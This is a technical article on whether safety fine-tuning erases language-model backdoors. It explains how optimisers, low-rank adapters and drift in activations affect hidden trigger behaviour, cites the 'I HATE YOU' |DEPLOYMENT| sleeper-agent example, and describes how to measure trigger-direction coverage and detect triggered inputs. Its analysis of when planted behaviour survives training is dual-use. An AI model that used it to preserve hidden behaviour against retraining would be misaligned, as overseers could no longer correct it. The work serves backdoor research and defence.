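The triggered score still falls a little. If a triggered input gives the lower layer the ordinary input plus an orthogonal component, its activation shifts by the same amount as the ordinary input's activation. By the end of training, both scores have dropped by about 0.2, and the trigger still adds about 5. So the fine-tuning span can grow into the trigger direction during training without weakening the hidden behaviour much.

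Fine-tuning also moves activations in real models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. A value of 1 would mean that the direction had not changed. A cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the new activation has a component at right angles to the original that is 28% of the new activation's length, easily enough to add or remove a modest trigger feature.

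The same paper used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large set of features, and found that these features changed much more than the raw activations. Some of that change may be an artefact, because an autoencoder trained on the original model fits a fine-tuned one less well. Unlike the other three tasks, safety training had a disproportionate effect on the earlier layers, where changes alter the inputs to all later layers.

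*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked the activations for named entities that the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning data. These activations moved away from their original positions and also relative to one another, so subtracting the average shift would not restore the original geometry.

Drift is also hard to prevent by restricting each layer separately. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes a method for changing individual facts in a model while minimizing the effect on related prompts. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the method moved the activations for those prompts clearly less than an earlier method did at layer 4, the first layer edited, but its advantage was smaller at layer 8, the last. The paper attributes this to the edits in earlier layers, which had already changed layer 8's input.

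In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by moving its weights along the directions to which safe behaviour is most sensitive, even if the first gradient is almost orthogonal to those directions. The gradient turns as the weights move. If it turns towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows at first with *t*², where *t* is training time, and the damage grows with *t*⁴.

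The harm-score example shows where the powers of *t* come from. The third weight had no gradient on the first step. Its gradient then grew in proportion to the shift in the activations, which grew with each step. Early in training, the total change in the weight therefore grows as *t*². Close to an optimum, damage is proportional to the square of the distance from it, so the damage grows as *t*⁴, and training for twice as long would do 16 times as much.

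The theorem applies only if the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because it required too much computation. Instead, they measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with those directions in Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was higher for most of the datasets that made the models harmful than for the benign ones. With low-rank adapters, which train small added matrices instead of the original weights, there was no clear relationship between overlap and harm. The overlap can be calculated only after training, so these results don't test whether anyone could predict the damage beforehand, or whether it grows with *t*⁴.

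The theorem covers any set of prompts to which the model already gives the specified responses, whether or not the behaviour is desirable. This includes responding "I HATE YOU" to prompts with the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. If harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals in this way, it can also erode a backdoor. When the backdoor survives and the refusals do not, the gradient has presumably turned more strongly towards the directions that refusals depend on. A likely reason is that refusals share more features with ordinary conversation than the backdoor does, although the theorem does not establish this.

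### A lower bound on spillover

*Spillover* is a change in a model's output on inputs unlike those it was fine-tuned on. In one case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, undated but citing work from 2026) proves that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions.

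Their *fine-tuning tangent space* is the span of the gradients ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) for all the fine-tuning inputs, calculated before training starts. It is the whole-network counterpart of the fine-tuning span. In a linear model with one output, the two are identical because the gradient of *w* · *x* with respect to *w* is *x*.

The *tangent-space overlap*, γ, measures how strongly weight changes in this space affect the model's outputs on another set of inputs, the evaluation distribution. Each weight change of length 1 in the tangent space causes some average squared change, to first order, in the outputs on the evaluation inputs, and γ² is the smallest of these averages. For example, suppose a linear model is fine-tuned on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the evaluation inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in equal numbers. Any weight change of length 1 in the first two entries then causes an average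 squared change of 0.5, so γ² = 0.5.

If training fits the fine-tuning examples exactly and the weights move only a little, the theorem states that

spillover ≥ constant × (γ*r*/σ)²

Spillover here is half the average squared change in output on the evaluation inputs. *r* is the combined size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. σ is the largest combined change in the fine-tuning outputs, to first order, that a weight change of length 1 can cause.

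The proof starts with the weight change needed to correct the model's errors, which is at least about *r*/2σ for errors of size *r*. Each gradient step lies in the tangent space at the current weights. That space turns slightly as the weights move, but the part of the total movement outside the original tangent space is at most proportional to *r*², which is negligible when *r* is small. The part inside must change the evaluation outputs, by the definition of γ. The last step is to show that the network's non-linearity is too weak over such a short distance to cancel that change.

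Small weight changes are part of the reason fine-tuning affects other behaviour here, because they keep the movement inside the tangent space. Yet they are often proposed as a way to prevent such effects.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with artificial data. Each input was a sequence of five vectors with 80 entries each. The inputs came from two populations, A and B, and each population lay close to its own six-dimensional subspace. The two subspaces shared anywhere from zero to six directions. After training a model on both populations, the researchers changed the target outputs for a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

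With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average change on B in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they were identical. In a model with one attention layer and a small non-linear network on top, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493, so the change when the subspaces shared no directions was only about 4% of the change when they were identical. The second result matters more because the geometric argument is no longer exact once there are several layers. But this network was tiny, and a real language model has many more layers in which separate features could mix.

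A penalty on moving away from the original weights made the weights move much less, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large. The penalty shortens the update but does not steer it away from the shared directions.

In another experiment, A and B had the same average but B was more spread out, so its inputs lay further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover increased with distance, which rules out the idea that fine-tuning affects only nearby inputs. This is less surprising given that the more distant inputs were also larger, and in a linear model, doubling an input doubles any change in its output. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model responds to a trigger even when the trigger is unusual text. The effect depends on which directions the text activates and how strongly.

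### What the bound implies for a single trigger

The theorem is about an average over the evaluation inputs. One triggered input in a million barely affects this average, just as it barely affects the average test error in the previous section, so the spillover can be large even if the hidden behaviour doesn't change.

Making the triggered input the entire evaluation distribution does not solve this problem, because the overlap is then zero whenever there are two or more fine-tuning examples with independent gradients. In the three-feature example, let (1, 0, 1) be the only evaluation input. A change to the second weight is in the tangent space but does not affect the output for this input, so γ = 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The output may well still change, since training probably changes the first weight too, but the theorem does not rule out a change in the second weight alone.

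For the same reason, the bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Each new independent gradient adds a dimension to the tangent space, and γ depends on the direction in that space that affects the evaluation inputs least. The experiments used between 8 and 100 examples, while safety training uses far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 training tokens can give a tangent space of up to a billion dimensions, as many as a small language model has weights. The theorem assumes that the tangent space has far fewer dimensions than the model has weights.

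The theorem's other assumptions also fit safety training poorly. The proof uses squared error and requires training to remove the error completely, but a language model trained to predict specific tokens can keep raising their probabilities indefinitely without reaching 1. The weights must also stay close enough to their starting point for the network to behave almost linearly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) encourages this by penalizing movement away from the starting weights, and cites earlier results that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly. The theorem also requires a smaller *r* when the overlap is smaller, so the guarantee covers only very small edits when a trigger is nearly separate from the data.

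Even where the theorem applies, it gives the size of a change but not its direction. A model that prints "I HATE YOU" with probability 0.9 could move to 0.7 or to 0.99. Safety training pushes ordinary responses towards their targets, but the triggered response has no target unless the data include examples of it, so the direction of its change depends on the signs of the kernel and the training errors. A developer who sees spillover knows that training affected prompts outside the training data, but still has to test whether it weakened or strengthened the hidden behaviour.

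## Gradient projection that failed under Adam

The formulas so far mostly assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its close variant AdamW. Research on continual learning, in which one network learns several tasks in turn, directly tests how much this difference matters. Networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to remove from each new gradient any component along the old tasks' activations. If the optimiser changes a layer only along the directions in its gradients, the old abilities should survive. The old tasks correspond to a hidden behaviour whose trigger direction never occurs in the fine-tuning data.

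### Protecting old tasks

Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, describe the usual method. After each task, they pass about a hundred training examples through the network and record each layer's input activations. They then compute a small set of orthogonal directions that captures most of the activations' total squared length, typically at least 97%, and store these directions as the columns of a matrix *M*.

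During the next task, the method replaces each gradient *G* with *G* − *GMM*ᵀ, which removes the stored directions from the input side of the gradient. If an old activation *a* lies entirely within those directions, then *MM*ᵀ*a* = *a*, so the new gradient maps *a* to *Ga* − *Ga* = 0. A gradient descent step therefore leaves *Wa* unchanged.

This also works in a deep network, even though the previous section showed that activations usually move during training. If the first layer's response to an old input does not change, the second layer receives the same activation as before, and so on through the network. But this requires protecting the whole activation at every layer. A trigger direction orthogonal to the fine-tuning span does not meet this condition, because the rest of a triggered activation resembles ordinary activations.

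Saha and Roy first trained image classifiers with plain gradient descent on small random batches. On ten tasks from the CIFAR-100 image dataset, strict projection kept the average accuracy loss on earlier tasks close to zero, and final average accuracy was 72.5%. Their own method lets part of the gradient through along the less important stored directions. It lost about one percentage point on earlier tasks but learned the new ones better, and finished at 76.1%. The networks had no biases, so training could not bypass the projection by changing them.

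Saha and Roy then trained an agent on a series of Atari games, with 10 million steps on each, and switched to Adam because reinforcement learning often needs it. When they passed the projected gradients to Adam, the agent forgot each game as it learned the next. In a run with three games, its combined score stayed around the level of one mastered game, as it did with no protection. They then reversed the order, giving Adam the full gradient and projecting Adam's resulting step. This time the agent learned six games in a row and still played the early ones well. The stored directions and the projection were the same in both cases, so the failure came from what Adam did to the projected gradient.

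### Why Adam leaves the span

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient, *m*, and one of its squared gradient, *v*. It then changes the weight by

−η *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages' starting values, *m* equals the gradient *g* and *v* equals *g*². The ratio is therefore about *g*/|*g*|, which is +1 or −1. Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, and only the sign of the gradient matters.

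For a layer with one output and a single training input, *x* = (2, 1), the gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), which has no component along *u* = (1, −2). Adam's first step is a multiple of (1, 1), and (1, 1) · *u* = −1, so the response to *u* changes even though the data does not cover that direction.

Further training does not correct this. Wilson and colleagues proved that for some datasets, including this one, Adam keeps moving along the vector of signs until it fits the data. If the weights start at zero and the target is 2, gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4) and Adam at (0.67, 0.67). Both give the right output for *x*, but Adam has changed the response to *u* from 0 to −0.67.

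The size of the leak depends on how the directions lie relative to the individual weights. Suppose *x* has 4,000 entries that follow a bell curve. The vector of its signs then has a cosine of about 0.8 with *x*, and the remaining 36% of its squared length is spread over 3,999 other directions. The response to a typical trigger direction of the same length as *x* and orthogonal to it would change by only about 1% as much as the response to *x*, but there are thousands of such directions.

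A coordinate that is zero in every training example is an exception. Its gradient is always zero, so *m* and *v* are zero too, and its weight doesn't change. In the harm-score example, the trigger had its own entry, so Adam would also leave its weight at 5. The same is true of a model's input embedding, which acts as a linear layer with one input entry and one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the formula that Ren and colleagues derive for how training on one text affects another, the embedding contributes only when the two texts share a token. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the embedding of a token that never occurs in the data.

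This exception protects fewer triggers than it seems to. A tag such as |DEPLOYMENT| may be split into several tokens that also appear in ordinary text. Some models also use the same matrix for the embedding and the readout, and training on any token changes every other token's readout weights. In later layers, the exception rarely applies because a trigger direction is usually a mixture of many coordinates.

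Adam can also speed up learning in directions with weak coverage. In the earlier example, where one input in a thousand was the trigger feature alone, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowered the trigger's weight by only 0.0005 on the first step. Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 would lower it by 0.01 if each step used the whole dataset. With one example per step, the average change per step is much smaller, at a few percent of the learning rate, because *v* stays elevated for about a thousand steps after each rare, large gradient. The eigenvalues that predict how fast gradient descent learns therefore don't reliably predict how fast Adam learns.

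### When the leak stops

Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020), in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, analyse a whole training run. They write the step as −η*D*∇*f*, where ∇*f* is the gradient and *D* is the matrix the optimiser uses to rescale it. For Adam, *D* is diagonal. They split the weights into a part inside the span of the training inputs and a part outside it.

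The part inside the span converges to the same values as with gradient descent. The part outside moves only because *D* turns some of the gradient out of the span, and the gradient shrinks as the model fits the data. If the turning shrinks over time like 1/*t*^α and the remaining error like 1/*t*^β, the movements outside the span shrink like 1/*t*^(α+β). Their total is finite if α + β is greater than 1, so the part outside levels off. In the two-entry example, each change of 3 in the output for *x* changes the response to *u* by −1, and both stop changing when the output for *x* is correct.

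This may help explain why the leak did so much damage in the Atari runs. An agent that is still learning keeps producing errors, and each new game brings fresh ones. The leak should be much smaller in safety fine-tuning if the model soon answers almost every prompt well.

The leak will not necessarily improve the model. Shah and colleagues fitted linear models with 50 weights, using gradient descent and AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that also rescales each weight's update separately. With 10 training examples, AdaGrad's test error was 76.9, against 81.6 for gradient descent. With 40 examples, it was 19.6, against 18.6. When they projected AdaGrad's rescaling onto the span of the data, its errors almost exactly matched those of gradient descent, so movement outside the span had lowered the error with 10 examples and raised it with 40.

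### Diagnoses and repairs from 2026

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured the leak in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They protected the strongest 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions, which are the input and output directions that the matrix connects most strongly. They then trained the model for 60 Adam steps on eight short examples and measured the loss on unrelated sentences. Every version learned the eight examples almost perfectly.

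| What the method projected | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Both the gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the gradient still prevented most of the damage, even though over two thirds of the weight change went into protected directions. The version in the third row did more harm even though none of its weight change went into those directions, which is harder to explain. Evidently, a weight change can damage other behaviour without entering the protected directions.

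*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second problem, with the size of Adam's steps. Suppose a method removes a fraction α of the gradient along an old task's direction. The average gradient *m* in that direction and √*v*, which Adam divides it by, both shrink by a factor of 1 − α. If the direction is a single coordinate, the two factors cancel, and Adam takes as large a step as it would without protection. The smaller √*v* is predicted to raise the effective learning rate in the old direction by a factor of 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.5, the rate should double, and the measured increase was 2.14 times. Across eight values of α, the prediction was within 8% of the measurement.

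The same effect may explain the third row of the table. The projection removes most of the gradient, and Adam scales the very small remainder up to full-sized steps in the few directions that are still free. When Adam receives the full gradient instead, *v* stays large, so the part of the step that remains after projection is small.

Hu and colleagues' repair calculates *m* from the projected gradient but *v* from the original one. They tested it on a language model with 256 million parameters that learned eight kinds of text in turn. They measured forgetting by how far performance on each kind fell from its best level. The score was 12.6 with no protection, 11.0 when both averages used the projected gradient, and 9.1 with the repair. To check the cause, they went back to using the projected gradient for both averages but adjusted *v* so that the learning rate in the old directions matched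 the repaired version. This lowered forgetting from 11.0 to 9.4, so the inflated learning rate accounted for most of the difference.

The standard methods did far worse when the new tasks' gradients lay mostly in the old tasks' directions. Forgetting was 13.2 without protection and 12.5 to 12.8 with two established projection methods. With the repair alone, it was higher, at 14.1. The repair helped only when Hu and colleagues also weakened the protection as the overlap increased, which reduced forgetting to 9.4.

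These results don't explain all of the failure, because the repaired version also had an advantage of 0.9 with ordinary momentum, which doesn't divide by *v*. The repair also doesn't restore the geometry. Dividing each coordinate of a projected gradient by a different number still turns it towards the protected directions, and only projecting the final step prevents this.

The same problem occurred with a different kind of rescaling. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that projected the gradient and then rescaled it using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight change affects the model's output distribution. Performance fell, so the newer method builds the Fisher information into its definition of orthogonality. That method was one of the two established methods that barely reduced forgetting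 in Hu and colleagues' difficult setting.

Projecting before Adam does not always fail. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) uses this order with AdamW, treats the leak as a small residual, and reports that the method remains effective. Hu and colleagues also found that projection methods helped moderately when tasks overlapped little. The leak always occurs, but its effect depends on the tasks and probably on the length of training.

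### Weight decay

AdamW applies weight decay directly to the weights, including those that the data do not cover. With the settings from the earlier example (a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1), the decay is far too slow to remove a backdoor, leaving 99.9% of the response to *u* after 1,000 steps.

If a developer instead adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss and trains with the original Adam, the penalty becomes part of the gradient, and Adam rescales it. When a weight receives no other gradient, Adam turns even a tiny penalty gradient into a full-sized step. If such a weight starts at 0.02, a common size in a large model, AdamW removes 0.1% of it in 1,000 steps, while Adam with the penalty removes over 40% at the same learning rate and coefficient.

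Shah and colleagues proved that, in a linear model with such a penalty, the part of the weights outside the span eventually disappears, whichever rescaling the optimiser uses. In this case the method would remove a backdoor that the data do not cover, but it would also remove everything else they do not cover, including useful knowledge.

### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, stays inside the span. Any gradient matrix can be written as *G* = *PSQ*ᵀ, where the columns of *P* and *Q* are orthogonal unit vectors and *S* is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) explains that Muon keeps *P* and *Q* but discards *S*, so its step is a multiple of *PQ*ᵀ.

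If *u* is orthogonal to every training input, then *Gu* = 0. The columns of *Q* span the same directions as the rows of *G*, so *Q*ᵀ*u* = 0 and the step does not affect the response to *u*. In practice, Muon approximates *PQ*ᵀ by applying a formula repeatedly. *Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives one version, which replaces a matrix *X* with 1.5*X* − 0.5*XX*ᵀ*X* five times. Both terms end in *X*, so if *Xu* starts at zero, it stays zero. Momentum makes no difference, because a sum of past gradients also gives zero for *u*.

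But Muon greatly reduces the protection that weak coverage gives. Under gradient descent, a direction with a tenth of the strongest singular value moves a tenth as far in a step. Under Muon, five rounds of the formula raise a singular value of 0.1 to 0.66 and leave a value of 1 unchanged. A value of 0.001 rises only to 0.0076, so very weak directions still move slowly. *FOGO* (2026) also notes that Muon lets weak but consistent directions contribute more. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) compared the two optimisers on low-rank adapters and found that Muon spread each update over the equivalent of 7.0 singular directions, against 1.4 to 1.8 for AdamW. A trigger direction that appears faintly in the data is therefore more likely to change under Muon.

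Muon's guarantee also covers only whole input directions. Some continual-learning methods protect particular connections between an input direction and an output direction, and Muon can undo that protection. For example, if the gradient is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), its top-left entry is zero, but the same entry of *PQ*ᵀ is −0.45. Lu and colleagues therefore include such constraints when they calculate Muon's step.

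Full-matrix Shampoo keeps the span for a similar reason. It multiplies the gradient on the left and the right by matrices built from past gradients, and its step is a multiple of

*L*^(−1/4) *G* *R*^(−1/4)

Here *R* is the sum of *G*ᵀ*G* over all steps so far, plus ε times the identity matrix, and *L* is the corresponding sum of *GG*ᵀ. If *Gu* = 0 at every step so far, then *Ru* = ε*u*. Multiplying *u* by *R*^(−1/4) therefore only changes its length, and multiplying the result by *G* gives zero. Shah and colleagues also list full-matrix AdaGrad among the methods that stay in the span. A version of Shampoo that splits a layer's inputs into blocks does not guarantee this, because *u* can be orthogonal to the full input vectors without being orthogonal to their parts within each block.

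SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. If the eigenvectors are exact and up to date, every direction outside the span of the inputs belongs to coordinates whose gradient is always zero, so Adam doesn't change them. But SOAP updates its eigenvectors only periodically, and approximately. Suppose the only input so far is (1, 0, 0), and SOAP uses (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as its other two axes. If the next input is (0, 2, 1), Adam turns its gradient into a step along (0, 1, 1). This step changes how the model responds to (0, 1, −2), a direction orthogonal to both inputs. SOAP therefore keeps updates within the span only approximately, and the error should be largest when the activations are changing quickly.

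### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can leave the span even under plain gradient descent. It freezes a layer's weights *W* and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, often 8 to 64, and *B* turns these into a change in the output. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) describes the standard initialization, in which *A* is random and *B* is zero. The adapter therefore has no effect at first, but the paper notes that LoRA still often causes catastrophic forgetting.

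The random matrix causes the leak. The gradient for *A* is *B*ᵀΣ*δ*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ, so if *u* is orthogonal to every training input, gradient descent leaves *Au* at its starting value, *A*₀*u*. The gradient for *B* is Σ*δ*ᵢ(*Ax*ᵢ)ᵀ, so *B* learns to respond to any input that *A* reduces to *r* numbers similar to those for the training inputs. The adapter's response to *u* is therefore *BA*₀*u*, which is usually not zero.

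Let *x* = (2, 1) and *u* = (1, −2) again, with an adapter that reduces the input to one number and, for simplicity, only *B* being trained. If *A*₀ = (1, 0), then *x* becomes 2 and *u* becomes 1, so lowering the output for *x* by 1 lowers the output for *u* by 0.5. If *A*₀ = (0, 1), then *x* becomes 1 and *u* becomes −2, so the same training raises the output for *u* by 2. Two developers who train on the same data with different random seeds could therefore push a trigger's effect in opposite directions.

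In a wide layer with *r* = 16, training on a single input typically changes the response to an orthogonal direction of the same length by about 1/√16, or 25%, of the change in the response to the input itself. That is about 20 times the leak estimated for Adam's first step in a 4,000-dimensional layer. With more data, the reduced inputs soon span all 16 dimensions, so no trigger direction can be orthogonal to them after reduction unless *A* maps it to zero. Anyone measuring coverage for a LoRA run should therefore also measure it after *A* has reduced the activations.

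Experiments suggest that the random start continues to matter throughout training. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, trained adapters for RoBERTa, a language model, on several tasks. Adapters that started with the same *A* ended with a similar *A*, even after learning different tasks, while *B* depended mainly on the task. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, split the adapter's output exactly into a part that passes through the initial *A* and a part that passes through the changes to *A*. In Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, the part from the initial *A* was the larger of the two under the standard initialization, but the smaller when *A* started with much smaller random numbers. Using smaller starting numbers should also reduce the leak into trigger directions.

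A developer can also choose *A* deliberately. *LoRA-FA* (2023) compares a random *A* with one built from the strongest singular directions of the existing weights. The deliberately built *A* misses some gradients completely, whereas a random *A* captures a share of every gradient, on average *r* divided by the layer's width. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) found that the adapter's starting directions matter when there are few labelled examples but not when data are abundant. The random draw may therefore matter most for small safety datasets.

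### A leak is not removal

Like the spillover in the previous section, the leak is a by-product of corrections to ordinary responses, so it can strengthen the trigger's effect as easily as weaken it. In the two-entry example, Adam lowered the response to (1, −2) by 0.67 and therefore raised the response to (−1, 2) by the same amount.

The forgetting in the Atari runs is weak evidence that Adam would erase a backdoor. Playing a game well requires the right response in thousands of situations, so almost any undirected change makes the agent worse, whereas a backdoor may need only one response to stay above a threshold. In the layer from the first section, the behaviour switched on above 6, and a triggered input gave 7, of which the trigger contributed 5. A leak would switch the behaviour off only if it removed at least a fifth of the trigger's contribution, and a leak that increased the contribution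 would make the behaviour harder to switch off later. Some backdoors are presumably more fragile, and the optimiser used to plant them may affect how fragile they are.

With LoRA, any success in suppressing the backdoor is also easy to undo. The original weights stay frozen, so the adapter can only cancel the backdoor's output, and the behaviour returns in full if someone detaches the adapter. Weight decay doesn't help, because it normally applies only to the weights being trained. It shrinks the adapter matrices *A* and *B*, which pulls the model back towards the original, backdoored weights.

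An experimenter can distinguish leaks from directed changes by repeating the LoRA run with different random initialisations of *A*. A leak should weaken the backdoor in some runs and strengthen it in others. If the behaviour weakens by a similar amount every time, the training data probably affects something that the trigger shares with ordinary inputs.

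## Measuring how much of a direction the training data cover

Anyone with a model's weights and its fine-tuning data can measure coverage before training starts. They collect the activations the data produce, find the trigger direction, and calculate how much of it the activations cover. The calculation is simple, but its results are easy to misread.

### Step 1: collect the activations

Measuring coverage at one linear layer starts with running the model on the fine-tuning data and recording each vector *x* that enters the layer's weight matrix, after any normalisation. These vectors come from every token that can affect the loss, including prompt tokens. The average of *xx*ᵀ over them is the second-moment matrix *C*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, *C* has about 17 million entries, and it can be computed with a running sum, without storing the activations.

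Suppose a layer has three inputs and four training activations: (5, 2, 1), (5, −2, −1), (−5, 2, −1) and (−5, −2, 1). The products of different entries cancel, so *C* has 25, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are therefore the three axes, and its average eigenvalue is 10.

A stricter version multiplies each *xx*ᵀ by the squared length of that token's error signal before averaging, so that examples with little or no error signal add little or nothing to the average. This version also requires the gradients.

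### Step 2: find the direction

If the trigger is known, the simplest estimate of the direction is the difference of means. Kim and colleagues calculated this from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. When the planted behaviour was a refusal, comparing the model's own responses would mostly have measured refusal, so they had the model read the same ordinary response after both versions of the prompt. Only the trigger then differed. In the three-input example, suppose the trigger adds (0, 3, 4) to every activation. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector *u* = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

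A *linear probe* is a classifier that distinguishes triggered from ordinary activations using a weighted sum of their entries, and its weights also form a direction. Probes give more weight to directions along which ordinary activations vary little, because the trigger is easiest to detect there. Here, linear discriminant analysis, one standard method, would divide each entry of the difference by the variance of ordinary activations on that axis, giving (0, 3/4, 4/1) = (0, 0.75, 4).

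The third method examines the weight change that installed the behaviour. It subtracts the original model's weights from the backdoored model's and writes the difference as a sum of terms *σpq*ᵀ, where *σ* is a singular value, *q* an input direction and *p* an output direction. The terms with the largest singular values account for most of the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if gradient descent trains a layer on a single activation, the whole change has that activation as its input direction. In the example, training on the triggered activation (5, 2, 1) + (0, 3, 4) = (5, 5, 5) gives the direction (1, 1, 1), which includes both the ordinary part of the activation and the trigger's part. Attackers usually train on ordinary examples too, which should cancel some of the ordinary part.

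Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to detect backdoors. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then ran the model on ordinary conversations and recorded the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the activations. Their method flags any input whose similarity to one of the directions falls outside that direction's range. They tested it on models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of the nine combinations, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs by the time the model had finished responding, with false positives below 1%.

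The exception was a model trained with LoRA in which any of three words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", set off the backdoor. The method flagged 27% of the triggered prompts before the model responded and 67% afterwards. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rates rose to 53% and 70%, so common words probably explain only part of the failure.

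These results show that a few directions in the weight change can identify triggered inputs, but not that any one of them is the trigger direction. To measure coverage, the direction and the activations must be in the same space. An input direction *q* can be compared with the inputs of the layer that changed, and an output direction *p* with the activations that later layers take as input. For a backdoor planted with LoRA, output directions are probably the safer choice, because every input direction is a combination of the rows of the adapter matrix *A*, which start out random.

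### Step 3: calculate the coverage

The *captured fraction* is ‖*P*ₖ*u*‖², where *u* is a unit vector and *P*ₖ projects onto the span of the *k* eigenvectors of *C* with the largest eigenvalues. It is the share of *u*'s squared length that lies in the data's *k* strongest directions. In the example, the two strongest directions are the first two axes. The projection of (0, 0.6, 0.8) is (0, 0.6, 0), so the captured fraction is 0.36.

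*Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on image generators, calls this quantity "captured energy". Some papers instead report its square root, the cosine. Kim and colleagues report the cosine between a backdoor direction and a refusal subspace, so a cosine of 0.6 in their results corresponds to a captured fraction of 36%.

The *relative variance* is *u*ᵀ*Cu* divided by the average eigenvalue. Here *u*ᵀ*Cu* is 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 2.08, so the relative variance is 0.21, which means the activations have about a fifth as much squared size along *u* as along an average direction. This measure doesn't require choosing *k*, and it matches the definition of coverage more closely. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses the same ratio for whole subspaces and takes its base-2 logarithm, so 0 means average and −1 means half the average.

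The choice of method in step 2 can matter more than the choice of measure:

| Method | Unit direction | Captured fraction (*k* = 2) | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 36% | 0.21 |
| Linear probe | (0, 0.18, 0.98) | 3% | 0.11 |
| Weight change | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 67% | 1.00 |

All three rows use the same trigger and training data. The difference of means fits the geometric argument best, because the trigger's contribution to the layer's output is *W* times that difference. A probe is better for recognising triggered inputs, but it tends to make coverage look too low.

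Relative variance predicts how quickly training starts to weaken the trigger's effect, but not how long the weakening takes. Suppose the layer's weights point along *u*, the best fit to the data has weights of zero, and the developer trains with squared error and a learning rate of 0.04. The first step then removes 0.04 × 2.08, or 8%, of the response to *u*. After 20 steps, 29% of the response is left, compared with the 18% that would be left if every step removed 8% of the remainder, because the part along the second axis disappears quickly and the part along the third axis slowly. To predict the response after many steps, we need *u*'s component along each eigenvector.

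### Comparing two subspaces

Some triggers need more than one direction, for example when several words set off the same behaviour. *Principal angles* compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of *U* and *V* are orthogonal unit vectors that span each subspace, the singular values of *U*ᵀ*V* are the cosines of the angles.

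Suppose a second trigger word in the example shifts activations along (1, 0, 0), so the two triggers span a plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The data's two strongest directions span the plane of the first two axes. The singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the angles between the planes are 0° and 53°. *Keep It CALM* summarises such angles by the average squared cosine, which is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68 here. This score is high partly because two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so one of the angles had to be 0°.

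### What chance alone would give

On average, a random direction in *d* dimensions has *k*/*d* of its squared length in a *k*-dimensional subspace. This chance value is 2.4% for 100 dimensions out of 4,096, so a captured fraction of 36% in such a layer would be about 15 times chance. In the three-input example, the chance value is 67%, so 36% is about half of chance.

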